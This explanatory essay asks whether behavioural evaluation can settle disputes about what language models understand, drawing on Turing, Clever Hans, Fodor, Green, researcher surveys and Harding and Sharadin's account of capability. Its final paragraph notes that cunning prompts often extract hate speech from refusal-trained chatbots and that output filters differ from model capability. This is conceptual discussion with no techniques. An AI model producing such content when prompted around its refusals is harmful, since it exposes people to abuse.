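# Whether evaluation can settle disputes about what AI systems can do and understand

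## What is being claimed when an AI system is said to have an ability

Evaluation in artificial intelligence (AI) means measuring what a system can do by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Most current debate about evaluation concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict words by training on enormous collections of text and that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who accept the same scores still disagree about whether a model understands what it reads, reasons, or has a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want).

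Some people hope that better tests will end disputes about what AI systems can do and understand. Others fear that the disputes will persist however good the tests get, because psychology has no agreed list of basic mental states and processes, so nobody can be sure what a test result is evidence of. Judging between these views is easier if we know what people commit themselves to when they make a capability claim, which is any statement that a system can do something or has some mental ability.

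### Three grades of claim

A hypothetical language model scores 90% on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a real test built from short everyday arguments. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model has to pick whether the statement that grand theft auto is a felony or the statement that it is not fits the argument.

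"It scored 90% on this test" is a score claim. It means only that the model's answers matched the answer key nine times out of ten on these questions, with those settings. Scores can change with elicitation (the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance) and with the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test). Two laboratories can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake. Because a score claim only reports a result, it stays true even if the model had seen the answers in training.

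"It can judge everyday arguments" is a task claim, and it covers questions that nobody has asked the model yet. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) explains how to draw conclusions about those questions from the ones that have been asked. It treats a subject as a scope of questions, often infinitely many, and proposes asking a random sample of them, which gives high confidence but never certainty. If our model gets 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn questions right, its rate across the whole scope is probably within about two points of 90%. Explanations also help, because a good explanation effectively answers many similar questions at once.

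The word "random" is a problem because people write test questions, and their habits leave patterns in them. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe an example in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. BERT, an early language model, reached a near-human score on the argument test. One research group noticed that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the right answer. When researchers altered the data so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of guessing. The task claim was no longer tenable, though the score claim was still true because BERT did get the original score.

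A model may also fail a test of an ability it has because the instructions were confusing, just as a pupil who knows the material can misread an exam paper. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Task claims are about competence, and some researchers have tried to make them precise with formal definitions of capability.

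"It understands arguments" and "it reasons" are mental claims. They add a commitment about what produces the answers, as well as predictions about quite different tasks, since someone who understands the argument about felons can usually explain it or notice when a new fact undermines it. People who make such claims also assume, usually without saying so, that "understanding" is something real that a system could have or lack. These claims are common. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* quotes "near-human levels of comprehension" and "top-tier reasoning capacities" as descriptions of LLMs. Even a test's name can imply a mental claim before anyone has run the test. Mitchell and Krakauer give the General Language Understanding Evaluation as an example.

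BERT's collapse removed the support for both the task claim and the mental claim. Mitchell and Krakauer doubt that passing the repaired test would justify a mental claim. The largest models can absorb correlations far too complex for people to spot, so any test might contain some that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations a shortcut if they produced everything that understanding produces.

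### Some terms from psychology and philosophy

All the tests described so far are behavioural evaluations, which judge a system by its outputs on chosen tasks without looking inside it. School exams work the same way. The alternative is interpretability, research that identifies the representations and computations inside a trained model.

Psychologists can rarely observe directly what they want to measure, so they infer it from tests. If one person can repeat seven digits backwards and another only four, for example, a psychologist infers a difference in working memory. An attribute inferred in this way is called a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. The original argument test had poor construct validity as a measure of understanding.

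A psychological kind is a category of mental state or process that supports explanation and prediction because its members share something real. Gold is a kind in this sense because anyone who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for the rest. "Things that fit in a suitcase" is a category that doesn't support such predictions. Memory and understanding may not be kinds either, since each of these everyday words may cover several unrelated processes. A cognitive ontology is the set of psychological kinds that exist according to a science of the mind.

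Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, which consists of what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. Injury causes pain, and pain causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. If functionalism is right, a machine could have mental states whatever it is made of. Its outputs may not be enough to establish that it has them, because the causal role includes relations among inner states, and two systems might reach the same answers through different inner processes.

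### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He replaced it with another question instead of trying to answer it by defining "machine" and "think." He argued that if common use fixed the meaning of those words, the answer would have to come from a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Typing hides voice and appearance, so that only intellectual abilities count. The game is an early operational criterion for AI, a rule that defines having a capability as meeting a passing standard on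 a particular test. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he did not claim that his replacement, the imitation game, was equivalent to it. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thinking that the machine could fail the game. He also admitted that "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution". The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, later compared AI with Disneyland, which makes lifelike copies of things without explaining them.

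Professor Jefferson had already argued in print that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already use a version of his imitation game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in a line of the candidate's sonnet, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. Turing thought a machine that could keep answering like this would be hard to dismiss. He added that anyone who still demanded proof of inner feeling would have to demand it of other people too, although we usually assume, by polite convention, that everyone thinks.

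### Clever Hans

Tests sometimes settle arguments about minds. In 1904, a horse in Berlin named Hans answered questions asked in German by tapping his foot. He appeared to add, read, spell, name the day of the week for a given date and pick out discordant notes. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, charged no admission and sincerely believed that Hans could think. Students of animal behaviour had long disagreed about whether animals form concepts, and Hans looked like proof that they do.

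A commission of thirteen men examined the horse that September and found no trickery. It had asked only whether the questioner was helping on purpose, but many people took its report to mean that Hans could think. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether he could. Pfungst wrote in *Clever Hans* that if Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer, then he could think independently and von Osten was right.

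The horse Hans could not read numbers or add. When he was shown number cards, he tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew what was on the card, but in 8% of 49 trials if nobody did. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into his ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 problems right. When the experimenters repeated the same problems knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

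So the horse was picking something up from the people around him. Tests with large blinders showed that he did this by sight. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, nobody could tell in a third of the trials whether Hans had looked round the edge. He answered 72% of those correctly, and von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signs.

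Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. Questioners bent their heads very slightly forward after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads slightly upward, and he stopped. The questioners had no idea they were doing it. An experimenter could get any answer he liked by making the movements deliberately, and could make the horse fail by suppressing them.

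The experiments worked because a horse that calculates should behave differently from one that watches the questioner when the questioner doesn't know the answer or is out of sight. Schillings, a prominent believer who took part in the tests, changed his mind. Von Osten raged at Hans when the first blinder trials failed, but he believed again the next day and later forbade further experiments. His continued belief is hard to attribute to weak evidence. Hans did have a remarkable ability to read movements that careful human observers missed. The experiments left open whether other animals form concepts.

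### Factual, verbal and ontological disputes

Suppose that Mira and Jonas have both studied the imaginary model with the 90% score and, unlike Pfungst, have no decisive test left to run. Researchers have removed the giveaway words, written fresh arguments and reworded the old ones, and the model still scores 90%. Mira says that the model understands arguments, and Jonas says that it doesn't.

Mira asks Jonas what he expects the system to get wrong. If he said it would fail on arguments about a board game invented last week, they would have a factual dispute, meaning that they expect different observations. They could then write the questions and test the system. But Jonas says it will probably do fine on those too.

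Two people who disagree about whether a model understands what it reads may be using "understands" in different senses. One may mean that the model has some experience of getting the point, while the other means only that it can answer, explain and apply what it has read. If so, each can accept what the other is saying, and the dispute is a verbal one that disappears once they use the word in the same sense. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "functional understanding" in bounded domains but denies them "human-like, experiential understanding", so a careless reader could quote it for either side.

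Jonas may refuse the offer. He says they are both talking about whatever goes on in people when they follow an argument. He thinks this is a distinct process, building a mental model of causes, and that the LLM does something else. Mira thinks any process that performs the same function is the same process. Their dispute is now ontological: they disagree about which mental kinds exist, and so about what the 90% is evidence of. Another thousand questions of the same sort won't change either of their minds, because both expect the same score.

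Disputes about an AI system's abilities tend to be about whether it "really has" an ability or merely behaves as if it did. People can use the phrase "really has" in different disagreements, so it's not clear from the phrase alone which one they are having, and they can switch from one to another within a single conversation.

### How researchers divide

Turing thought it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll, but specialists have since been polled on a similar question. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). One item stated that some generative model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took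 a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer cite the result as a sign of how stark the division is, and give the sample as 480. That many people completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all the researchers who met that criterion.

The item asked what some model could do in principle, not what the systems of 2022 could do. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Some of the even split may therefore reflect different definitions of "understand". Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images and other data. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language,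 so some respondents must have thought that a model could learn to understand language from text but that no text-only test could show it.

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers in fields including NLP, machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 80% of respondents agreed that generalization, adaptability and reasoning matter for intelligence, 29% called current LLM-based systems intelligent, and 62% said no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

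Only 36% of respondents ticked language understanding as something the systems lacked, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a shift from the even split in 2022. That interpretation is shaky because the questions differ, and leaving a box empty doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent thinks the ability is present. For example, 47% did not tick embodiment (being situated in a physical environment), which ChatGPT plainly lacks.

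Opinion also varies with academic field. When *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asked whether LLMs know things in practice, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. All three polls predate the much stronger models of 2026, but better scores have not brought agreement about what lies behind them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the question of what LLM performance reveals about the underlying cognition "highly disputed".

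## The case that agreement on mental kinds must come first: Fodor and Green

Better scores may have failed to bring agreement because psychologists have never settled what they are evidence of. Christopher Green (1996), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, argued in *Fodor, functions, physics, and fantasyland* that no program was likely to be generally accepted as intelligent until psychologists reached some agreement about what minds contain. He started from a remark about Disneyland by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose own complaint about AI was different.

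### Fodor's reply to Dennett

Fodor believed that the mind is a kind of computer. In his theory, thinking is computation over inner symbols that stand for things in the world and combine as words do in a sentence. He called this system of symbols the language of thought.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was baffled that Fodor, who believed this, took so little interest in AI, where people were trying to build such systems. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Dennett (1991) asked why Fodor didn't devise a better model if he thought the existing ones were faulty. He supposed that Fodor considered the whole enterprise of "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), meaning programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, ill-founded.

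Fodor replied in the same book, *Meaning in Mind*, and more or less accepted the criticism. In the passage Green quotes, he said that GOFAI's fault lay in its method for turning its picture of the mind into science, not in the picture itself. It tried to model "gross observable variance", the whole untidy range of visible behaviour. Physicists, he pointed out, don't work by building a replica of the world that could fool someone during a chat, and "we do not think of Disneyland as a major scientific achievement".

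Each falling leaf drifts differently, depending on its shape and the wind. A theme-park designer could copy this motion convincingly with wires and fans and learn nothing about gravity. Physicists learned about gravity from simpler cases, such as pendulums and balls rolling down slopes, in which air makes little difference.

Simplifying like this works only if the subject has parts that behave in isolation roughly as they do within the whole. Fodor himself had said in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in a passage that Dennett quotes, that a successful science needs such parts. He thought perception had them but doubted that belief formation did, since almost anything a person knows may bear on what she should believe next.

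*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) raises a related worry about laboratory experiments. It reviews evidence that more natural experiments can produce different behaviour and engage brain systems differently, and recommends richer tasks and broader models. If that is right, psychologists can't simply strip a problem down as physicists do. But unlike Disneyland's engineers, they would still be looking for principles that explain behaviour.

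### Matching inputs to outputs

Fodor believed that the mind is computational but rejected AI as a way of studying it, because he wanted to know which computations people perform. As a functionalist, he identified mental states by their causal roles. Green reports that he also warned that functionalism explains nothing if any mapping from inputs to outputs is acceptable. Green gives the example of a psychologist who wants to explain how people answer questions on many topics. If she proposes that they have a "question-answering function", which maps every question to its answer, she has only redescribed the ability.

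Computational functionalists avoid such empty answers by accepting only functions that a Turing machine could carry out. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads, writes and erases symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Anyone who proposes a question-answering function then has to write out the table.

Even a program that works may not explain how people do the same thing. Suppose one program multiplies two-digit numbers by looking up the product in a stored table, and another uses repeated addition. Their answers are identical, but at most one works the way a particular person does. In *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, Georges Rey (2018) writes that AI researchers largely aim to build machines that solve problems, whether or not the machines do so in anything like the way people do. He adds that a functionalist can believe in inner states that never show up in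 behaviour, so Fodor's theory gave him no reason to accept the imitation game as a test of intelligence.

Fodor accepted that behaviour could support a theory of the mind. In *Psychological Explanation* (1968), which Dennett quotes, he called it "a question of fact" whether an organism's behaviour comes from processes equivalent to a machine's. He thought a researcher could establish that it does by showing that the psychological theory built into the machine's program accounts adequately and simply for the organism's behaviour. But he objected to making imitation the goal, because a researcher can succeed at imitation without having any theory to support.

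### What Fodor thought was known

*Psychological Explanation* mainly attacked behaviourism, the view that psychology should study behaviour and not inner causes. Many philosophers thought the only alternative was belief in a non-physical soul. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes Fodor's alternative to both, which was that behaviour is caused by inner mental states and that these are states of a physical system.

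Fodor's essay "Special Sciences" (1974) defended the categories of psychology against people who expected physics to replace them. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have almost nothing physical in common, but economists can make useful generalisations about money. Fodor thought that two creatures could similarly share a belief even if physicists found no interesting similarity between their brains, so a psychological kind could be real without matching any physical kind.

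Fodor was a realist about beliefs and desires, and his evidence was that everyday psychology works. In his example, a stranger phones him in New York from Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says yes and names his flight, and days later the two men meet at the airport. Anyone could have predicted the meeting from what the men believed and wanted, and no one could have predicted it so easily in any other way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected a mature psychology to keep states that are about things and cause behaviour. He left it to research to discover exactly which states those are, and suspected the everyday notion of belief was too vague to survive unchanged.

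In *How the mind works*, Fodor (2006) wrote that nobody knows what makes any mental state conscious, how the brain implements cognitive states, or how cognition develops or evolved. But he was quite sure that people put petrol in the tank because they don't want the car to stop and believe it will stop without petrol.

None of this depended on a consensus among psychologists. According to Rey, when Fodor began attacking antirealism, various forms of it had dominated the philosophy and psychology of mind since the 1920s. He also did research without waiting for his opponents to agree with him. In the 1960s he and the psychologist Tom Bever played listeners short bursts of noise during sentences and found that people misjudged where in the sentence the noise had occurred, apparently because of the sentence's grammatical structure.

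### Systematicity

Fodor's theory also gave him something to test. In 1988 he and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think some thoughts can also think others built from the same parts. In Rey's example, anyone who can think "I'll leave if he speaks" can also think "I'll speak if he leaves". The language of thought explains why, since a system that builds the first thought from reusable symbols already has everything it needs to build the second. It also explains why people can keep forming new and longer thoughts with no obvious limit.

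A researcher can therefore use the theory to decide which questions to ask. If a system can handle one member of such a pair but fails on the other, it isn't using the kind of structured symbols that Fodor had in mind. He and Pylyshyn aimed the argument at connectionism, the study of networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. They claimed that such a network might happen to be systematic but nothing in its design required it to be.

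Large language models, which descend from those networks, easily handle everyday pairs like Rey's. This doesn't quite answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why a thinker that has one ability must have the other. Extensive training might produce both abilities without making either depend on the other. Researchers would have to vary the training or look inside the network to find out.

Systematicity supports Fodor's view that a theory of mental states can produce better tests than a plan to imitate people. It's less helpful to Green, because Fodor and Pylyshyn designed the test while their field was deeply divided, and connectionists who rejected the language of thought still tried to meet the challenge. Fodor thought the reply from one of them, Paul Smolensky, contained no connectionist theory of systematicity, but the two sides agreed that there was something to explain.

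### Green's Disneyland

Green extended the comparison with Disneyland into an argument about evidence. The real park convinces only small children, so he imagined an Ideal Disneyland where visitors who behave normally can't tell the rivers, animals and people from real ones. But a visitor who follows the river far enough finds a very large tap, and one who cuts open an animal may find circuits. If no investigation of any kind could reveal a difference, Green argued, the river would be a real river and that part of the park would be an ordinary part of Anaheim. So "indistinguishable" always means indistinguishable by the investigations that somebody has allowed.

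Green found it paradoxical that AI researchers had embraced the imitation game, which allows only typed conversation. Cognitive scientists had defeated behaviourism by insisting on studying the mind's internal workings, yet some of them now wanted to judge machines by behaviour alone. He also pointed out that an interrogator may fail to spot the machine only because she doesn't know what to ask.

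His remedy mostly keeps Turing's rules. An assistant interrogator climbs into the machine, works out which question would trip it up, and passes that question to the main interrogator without saying why it matters. The main interrogator still doesn't know which contestant is the machine, so she can't be prejudiced against it. The researchers who exposed BERT's weakness did something similar, but they found it by studying the test's questions rather than the machine.

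Looking inside helps only if the investigator can interpret what she finds. Suppose a visitor to Ideal Disneyland feels an earthquake, digs, and uncovers the machine that shook the ground. If she knows what causes real earthquakes, she has exposed a fake. If she knows no geology, she may decide that she has discovered what causes earthquakes. Green thought psychologists were like the visitor who knows no geology, because they didn't know what makes a cognitive state real. If they found a mechanism inside an artificial system, they couldn't tell whether they had exposed a fake or discovered something about cognition.

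AI researchers mostly build machines rather than investigate them. Green thought they were relying on the hope that matching enough human behavior would leave only one possible program, the one people run. He illustrated this with a cipher from the philosopher John Haugeland, in which each letter stands for another. The coded words "clb" and "fjb" could be any two three-letter words that share only their last letter. Adding "bzb" and "czc" rules out most of the possibilities. The four words might still be "tip, cup, pop, tot" or "god, red, dad, gag", but a longer message would eventually leave only one solution. Similarly, many programs can produce one grammatical sentence, fewer can produce a hundred, and perhaps only one could produce every sentence of English.

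Green objected that no one ever has all the behaviour, because it is infinite, and infinitely many programs fit any finite sample. Even solving the cipher requires assuming that each letter always stands for the same other letter, which wasn't true of the German Enigma code that Turing worked on.

Green recognized that this argument proved too much, since infinitely many theories also fit any finite set of observations in physics, and physicists still make progress. Perhaps, then, AI programs are theories of cognition in a field a few centuries behind physics. Against this, he argued that Newton's laws cover both baseballs and planets, whereas a typical AI program covered something like one class of reasoning problem. He added that physicists have long agreed on what they are trying to explain, while psychologists still argue about whether thoughts belong in their theories at all.

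Green concluded that no program, however human its behaviour, was likely to "gain consensus as an example of true intelligence" in the climate of the time, because anyone who rejected the psychological assumptions behind it would dismiss it as a clever contrivance. He recommended doing the conceptual analysis before building the machines, just as the theory of the internal combustion engine came before the engine. He thought that building a mind without such a theory was about as likely as a toddler rediscovering the architecture of the dome with toy blocks.

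### Does the argument work?

Green's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a machine does, or has inside it, is evidence of a mental state only in the light of some account of what that state is.
2. Psychologists have no agreed account of the basic mental states and processes.
3. People who hold different accounts will reach different verdicts on the same machine.
4. So no machine is likely to win consensus as truly intelligent until psychologists reach some agreement.

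The conclusion is about consensus, so there may still be a fact about which machines are intelligent. Rocks slipped along faults before any geologist said so. One of psychology's competing schools may already be right, and its members could then judge a machine correctly even if everyone else disagreed. Green doesn't deny this, but he shifts between saying that psychologists disagree and saying that they don't know. The earthquake example is about ignorance, which is worse than disagreement because if there are no geologists, a visitor who knows no geology has no expert to rely on.

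Even a visitor who doesn't know what causes earthquakes can do more than Green allows. She could notice that the park's earthquakes happen on the hour and stop at the fence, or dig under an earthquake somewhere else and find no machine. Comparing the park's earthquakes with real ones would show that they have different causes, even before anyone knew what causes real ones. Psychologists can do this too, because they have plenty of real people to compare with their machines.

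Green could reply that a difference in causes isn't always enough. Volcanoes cause some earthquakes and slipping faults cause others, but both are real earthquakes. To rule out the machine but not the volcano, the visitor needs to know which differences matter. This problem is especially awkward for functionalists, who think that very different physical systems can share a mental state. If a language model and a person reach the same conclusion by different steps, functionalism alone doesn't settle whether both reasoned, because the answer depends on how finely one sorts the steps into kinds. Comparison can show that two systems differ, but deciding whether the difference disqualifies one of them still requires something like an agreed ontology.

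Green admits that finite data underdetermine every science, which weakens his case but doesn't defeat it. He can no longer use the infinity of possible programs as an objection to AI in particular, so he has to rely on AI's narrow scope and psychology's lack of an ontology. The objection about scope is much weaker now than it was in 1996, because a single language model can translate, write programs and discuss Newton, which no system could do then. But broad ability isn't the same as a broad theory, and having a model that translates doesn't by itself provide a theory of translation.

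Scientists have ordinary ways of choosing between explanations that fit the same data. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) agree with Fodor that reproducing behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. They discuss a study in which models solved numerical versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test of reasoning, about as well as people did. They think a match like this shows at most that such a system could reproduce the human pattern. To learn more, researchers should state in advance which feature of a model's output corresponds to which human measurement, choose conditions for which rival theories predict different results, and compare models that differ in one component to see which components the human pattern requires. Psychologists could do all this without first agreeing on a complete list of mental kinds,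 though they would still need a hypothesis about the process they were testing.

Green doesn't specify how much agreement is enough, only that there must be "some consensus" and that scientists needn't settle every ontological question before they start. His comparison with physics makes the requirement look clearer than it is. He says nobody ever disputed that physics should explain falling bodies and the movements of the planets. But people can agree about what needs explaining while disagreeing completely about which forces or substances explain it. Psychologists also agree about some of what needs explaining. For example, they agree that the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, persists after a person has measured the lines.

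Showing that a system lacks an ability probably takes less agreement than showing that it has one, because it may be enough that the system fails a requirement all the theories share. Pfungst didn't need a theory of arithmetic to show that the horse Hans couldn't add. On any sensible account of adding, whether Hans answers correctly shouldn't depend on whether the questioner knows the answer, so people who disagreed about animal minds could accept the result. If Hans had kept answering correctly with blinders on, they would have had more to argue about, because different theories require different things of a creature that really adds, and he might have had to satisfy all of them.

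The prediction has held up so far. NLP researchers split almost evenly in 2022 on whether a text-only model could understand language, and philosophers and computer scientists later disagreed about whether language models know anything. This supports Green less than it seems to, because people would also split if they were using "understand" in different senses, or if the systems they had in mind were borderline cases. Green's explanation more specifically predicts that verdicts should follow people's theories of the mind more closely than they follow the machine's results, and none of those polls tested that directly.

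### Dennett's retort

Dennett disagreed about who was holding up progress. He joked that Fodor was defending the opinions of his grandmother, who believes in beliefs and expects science to agree with her. He thought Fodor had spent years trying to refute AI from first principles without examining the programs, an approach that had never worked out well for philosophers. When philosophers tell scientists that a kind of model can't succeed, he wrote, their own categories usually turn out not to match the divisions in nature, and the rejected models gradually come back into use.

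Dennett's best evidence came from Fodor's own work. Fodor had argued that a science needs separable parts and that the central processes of belief don't have any. Dennett took this to imply that there could be no science of those processes, which would rule out both AI and whatever was supposed to replace it. He asked, on behalf of the people building models, "how come we're advancing and you're retreating?"

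This is awkward for Fodor, who told AI researchers to do better science but also gave reasons to think that a science of central cognition was impossible. Rey reports that Fodor and many others thought the limitations of AI had borne out his pessimism. The systems of 2026 have far fewer of those limitations, and they often bring in relevant facts from unexpected places, which is roughly what Fodor thought would be hard for computers. He could still say that engineers have become much better at building Disneylands. Dennett's boast was about understanding the mind, and better chatbots don't necessarily show progress on that.

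The retort is more damaging to Green's view that psychologists should agree on an ontology first. If model-builders often discover that the old categories were wrong, psychologists might agree on a bad ontology, and building and testing models could help them find a better one. Dennett's own theory of belief goes further and denies that there is always a deeper fact for the right ontology to capture.

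### Decoys and a disputed proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) defend Fodor's distinction between a computational mind and a useful AI program. They accept that cognition may be computation and that mathematics about computation can help psychologists. For instance, if the reasoning a theory describes would take the brain longer than the age of the universe, that counts against the theory, however well it fits an experiment. But they reject what they call makeism, the belief that building cognition is enough to explain it. They call current AI systems "decoys" and argue that psychologists who mistake them for minds end up with an impoverished idea of human thought.

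Green doubted that anyone would recognise a mind if engineers built one. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that engineers can't build a humanlike mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She must use these examples to find a program that behaves in humanlike ways and fits in her computer's memory.

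The passing standard is very low. Suppose that there are 100 possible behaviours and that people might show any of five in a given situation. A program that picks at random is right 5% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's has to beat that only slightly. In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *s* is a situation, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in it, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *n* measures how complex situations can be. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

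The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to another one. A computer scientist receives samples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts every answer, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. By an earlier theorem, no efficient method can always tell which is true, given the usual assumptions about hard problems. But if Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, the computer scientist could run it on the samples and check the resulting program on new ones. If that program did noticeably better than guessing, the first case would be true. Dr. Ingenia therefore has no such method, and van Rooij and colleagues infer that the resources needed for humanlike AI become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life.

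The step from the theorem to human beings is doubtful, and *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) challenges it. One gap is visible in the proof itself. The yes-or-no samples can come from any source, and van Rooij and colleagues say that the problem has no special connection to human cognition. The theorem therefore rules out only a method that learns efficiently from every possible source, and human behaviour might be one of the easier sources to learn from. To close the gap, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

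Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that rigorous, unbiased testing would quickly show that current systems behave in qualitatively different ways from people. They say the systems seem humanlike only because the tests are too easy. Someone who thinks the systems really are humanlike expects the opposite result, so this is a factual dispute that better evaluation could settle. Green's argument includes no such prediction, and Green expected the debate about intelligence to continue even if the machine behaved just like a person.

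## The case that evaluation is enough: defining a capability by what a system reliably does

A company that wants a language model to translate its contracts needs to know how often the translations will be right, and it can leave that debate to philosophers. If a critic objects that the model doesn't really translate, the company can ask which contracts the model will get wrong. The company can test the model on any contracts the critic names, but if the critic expects no mistakes, the objection gives the company no reason to do anything differently.

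People who think evaluation is enough treat all capability claims in this way. They define a capability as a reliable disposition to succeed, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and someone who knows exactly which knocks would break it doesn't need to ask whether it's "really" fragile. Regulators are in much the same position as the company. One who worries that a model could help criminals break into a power station can investigate that without deciding whether the model understands electricity. If this is right, nobody has to wait for the agreement on mental kinds that Green wanted.

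### Bridgman's rule

The physicist Percy Bridgman defended a very strict version of this idea in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that physicists talked about distant events happening "at the same time" without any procedure for checking whether they did. Bridgman wanted to rule out such talk, so he proposed that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations a scientist performs when applying it. On this view, called operationalism, the length of a table is just the result of laying a measuring rod along it.

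Astronomers can't measure the distance to the sun with a rod, so they calculate it from light and angles. Bridgman accepted that, strictly, these different operations yield a different concept that ought to have its own name. Critics have treated this as a reason to reject operationalism, because it implies that every new test defines a new concept. On this view, a laboratory that replaced its mercury thermometers with electrical ones would no longer be measuring temperature, and its scientists couldn't say that the new thermometers were more accurate.

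AI researchers replace their tests far more often than that. If "understanding arguments" just means passing the original Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, then BERT did understand arguments, and the researchers who removed the giveaway words invented a second ability, which BERT happened to lack, rather than exposing anything. Hardly anyone would describe it like that, because both versions of the test were meant to measure the same ability.

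A more careful defender can define a capability by success across a range of questions and conditions, including ones nobody has tried yet. Adding a question to the test then needn't change the definition. But the defender has to say what belongs in the range, and what to conclude when a model fails or succeeds for a reason unrelated to the capability.

### Success when the model tries

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer the most developed answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, they think a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to try.

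Harding and Sharadin build up to this with the example of Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One right answer could be luck, so he has to be reliable over many vases. He might fail in a dark room, but he would still have the ability. This suggests that Kevin has the ability if he reliably gets the answer right under at least some conditions. They suspect that most people who evaluate AI have something like this in mind.

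Kevin could meet that standard without being able to spot forgeries. He may have memorised the labels on these vases, or be picking out the most battered ones, which happen to be the forgeries in this collection. Language models can succeed by coincidence too. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly without adding the numbers.

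The word "try" is meant to exclude these cases. Harding and Sharadin say a model is trying to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This doesn't assume that the model has a will. They propose checking by changing the prompt. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the sum, such as 23 to 24, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't, such as "+" to "plus". The model that always outputs 57 doesn't respond to the new sum, and a model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 will probably change its answer when only the wording changes. A model that says 56 may still be trying to add but be bad at it.

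The tester writes many questions and gives them to the model under several sets of conditions, varying the prompts and the harness. She discards the answers that fail the check and measures how often the rest are right. If the model is reliable under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

This definition helps explain why a cunning prompt can often get hate speech from a chatbot trained to refuse such requests. Developers train chatbots to refuse by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. According to Harding and Sharadin, this training mostly changes how often the model tries to write hate speech and has little effect on what happens when it does try. They also distinguish the model from the product. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the product would be unable to produce hate speech, although the model inside it still could.

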